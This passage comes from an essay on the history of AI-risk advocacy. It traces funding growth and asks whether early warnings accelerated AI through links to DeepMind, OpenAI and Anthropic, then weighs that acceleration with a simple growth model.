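Funding has grown. FHI had a budget of about $1 million in 2013, and MIRI received $1.2 million in donations in 2014. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that the world spent about $50 million on preventing AI catastrophes in 2020. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy offered $40 million in a single call for technical research. Governments had also begun funding the work by then. Britain committed £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute.

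The early organisations can claim credit for most of the work done before about 2015, because hardly anyone else was funding it. Since 2022, AI itself has drawn far more people to the field than any essay has. Many of these newcomers would have joined without Yudkowsky or Bostrom, but they joined a field that already had research problems, teachers and grant-makers.

### Did the warnings speed AI up?

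The early organisations may also have helped to create what they feared. In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote, apparently half in jest, that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate human-level AI. Altman said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in building it, helped DeepMind raise money, and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up AI. In *The Plan to Singularity*, published in January 2000, he set 2010 as the target date for the Singularity and wrote that 2005 would be better. He changed his mind over the next few years, as he came to think a superintelligent machine would not automatically be moral. The institute's own attempts to build AI had no visible effect on the field. If the institute sped up AI at all, it did so by influencing people who were better at building it.

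#### DeepMind's first investor

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build human-level AI. In 2008, the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch had given Legg a $10,000 prize for his research on machine superintelligence. Hagey (2025) reports in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* that Yudkowsky inspired one of the founders and helped connect the company with Thiel.

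Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the Singularity Summit in August 2010. Thiel gave a party at his San Francisco house around the time of the conference, and Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, expected about a minute with him. By his own account, he had spent months deciding how to use it. According to The New York Times' *Ego, Fear and Money*, the living room had a chess board. Hassabis talked about why the bishop and the knight are worth the same although they move so differently. Thiel was interested enough to invite the founders back the next day.

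*DeepMind and Google* puts Thiel's investment at £1.4 million of the £2 million the company raised. Business Insider gives about $2.25 million, the same amount at the exchange rate of the time. Tallinn has corrected accounts that call him a founding backer. He wrote in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that his fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

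Thiel did not write his cheque out of fear of superintelligence. At the 2009 Summit he had told the audience that his greatest worry was that the Singularity would take too long. People who wanted to prevent a disaster met others at the conference who wanted superintelligent machines as soon as possible, and the organisers could not control who did business with whom.

#### Fear of Google and the founding of OpenAI

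Fear influenced OpenAI much more directly. Musk told Hassabis about his plan to settle Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth, and Hassabis replied that it would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind, partly to stay close to the technology.

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind for around $600 million. Musk did not trust Larry Page, Google's co-founder, to take the danger seriously, and the two argued about it at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. They then stopped speaking, according to an extract from Gary Rivlin's book *AI Valley* in Big Think. A few weeks later Musk met Altman and others at the Rosewood Hotel in California, where they conceived OpenAI.

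In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's book. In May he sent Musk an e-mail that later became public in a lawsuit between them. Much as Szilard had reasoned about Germany and the atomic bomb, Altman wrote that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first.

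The e-mail is better evidence of Altman's motives than his 2023 remark, because he wrote it privately and before the company existed. It doesn't prove that fear was his only motive, since he may also have wanted to build the most important technology in history and welcomed a reason why he had to.

Dario Amodei and others left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei had advised GiveWell on AI risk for its 2015 study, and Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round. So people who took superintelligence seriously early on helped found or finance three of the leading AI companies.

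### Would it have happened anyway?

Defenders usually argue that companies would have built very capable AI anyway, and that it is better if the people building it are worried about it.

The history of the technology supports the first half of this fairly well. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto made the breakthrough that revived neural networks, using processors made for video games. Within months Google, Microsoft and Baidu were bidding for their three-person company, which Google bought for $44 million. DeepMind also made an offer, but the other bidders had recognised AI's commercial value without the Singularity Summit. If Thiel had turned Hassabis down in 2010, Hassabis could probably have found another investor two or three years later. In 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The same year a team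 at Baidu showed that neural networks improve predictably with more data and larger models, more than two years before OpenAI's better-known paper on the subject.

OpenAI's first researchers also mostly came from other AI laboratories. They changed employers when they joined, but they would very likely have kept working on AI if the company had not existed.

OpenAI invested in larger models sooner and more heavily than its competitors, and it was the first to release a capable chatbot to the public. Google had announced a similar system, LaMDA, in May 2021 but had not released it when ChatGPT came out 18 months later. Google then rushed to release its own chatbot, and investment rose across the industry. Without OpenAI, this would probably not all have happened so soon. An acceleration of a year or two seems plausible, although nobody has measured it.

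Safety research contributed to this as well. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed methods for learning from human judgements partly to make AI safer, and these methods also made language models pleasant enough to sell. MIRI kept its own research private by default for years because it feared speeding up superintelligence, as one of its employees confirmed in a comment on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*.

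The claim that worried founders behave better has some support. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded seven AI companies on safety. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, while Meta got a D and the Chinese company DeepSeek failed. But the institute comes from the same movement as the founders it graded well, and it gave none of the seven companies more than a D for their plans to control superhuman AI. Musk's later company, xAI, got a D overall, although Musk has spoken about the danger more often than most founders. Concern can also fade under commercial pressure. In 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured, but *Fortune* reported the next year, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received it.

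### What could settle the argument

The disagreement is about what would have happened without the warnings. No single document can resolve it, but some evidence would still help.

Records of the other investors DeepMind's founders approached in 2010, and of their reasons for refusing, would show how hard it was to replace Thiel and whether the company depended on someone who already believed in the Singularity. For OpenAI, the most useful evidence would be the internal plans Google had for releasing LaMDA before ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI changed little if Google already intended to release LaMDA in 2023, but a great deal if Google meant to hold it back indefinitely.

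Independent discoveries would help show how much the early organisations affected the technology itself. If unconnected groups regularly reached the same results within months, removing one early organisation would have delayed the field by only those months. But laboratories read each other's papers. A Chinese model that appears a year after an American one may be a copy, so it is weak evidence of how long the Chinese team would have needed alone. Baidu's 2017 result avoids this problem because it came first.

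Even if we knew how much the warnings sped up the arrival of superintelligence, we would have to weigh that against the good they did. Suppose we judge them by how many people are working on safety when superintelligence arrives. If the safety field grows at a rate *g* each year, bringing the date forward by *t* years makes the field smaller on arrival by a factor of (1 + *g*)^*t*. The warnings did more good than harm only if they enlarged the field by more than that factor. With growth of 40% a year, the factor is 1.4 for one year, about 2 for two years and 3.8 for four.

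The early writers very likely more than doubled the size of the field as it stood in 2015, when there was hardly anyone else in it. It is less clear that they doubled the field of 2025, since ChatGPT attracted so many of the newcomers. But if the field grows because of the technology, it would have grown later had the technology come later, so the acceleration did less harm than the formula suggests.

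The formula also treats researchers and time as interchangeable. Negotiating a treaty or changing the law takes years even with plenty of expert advice. A larger field therefore would not make up for a lost year in the kind of preparation that Hibbard wanted and that MIRI now wants too.
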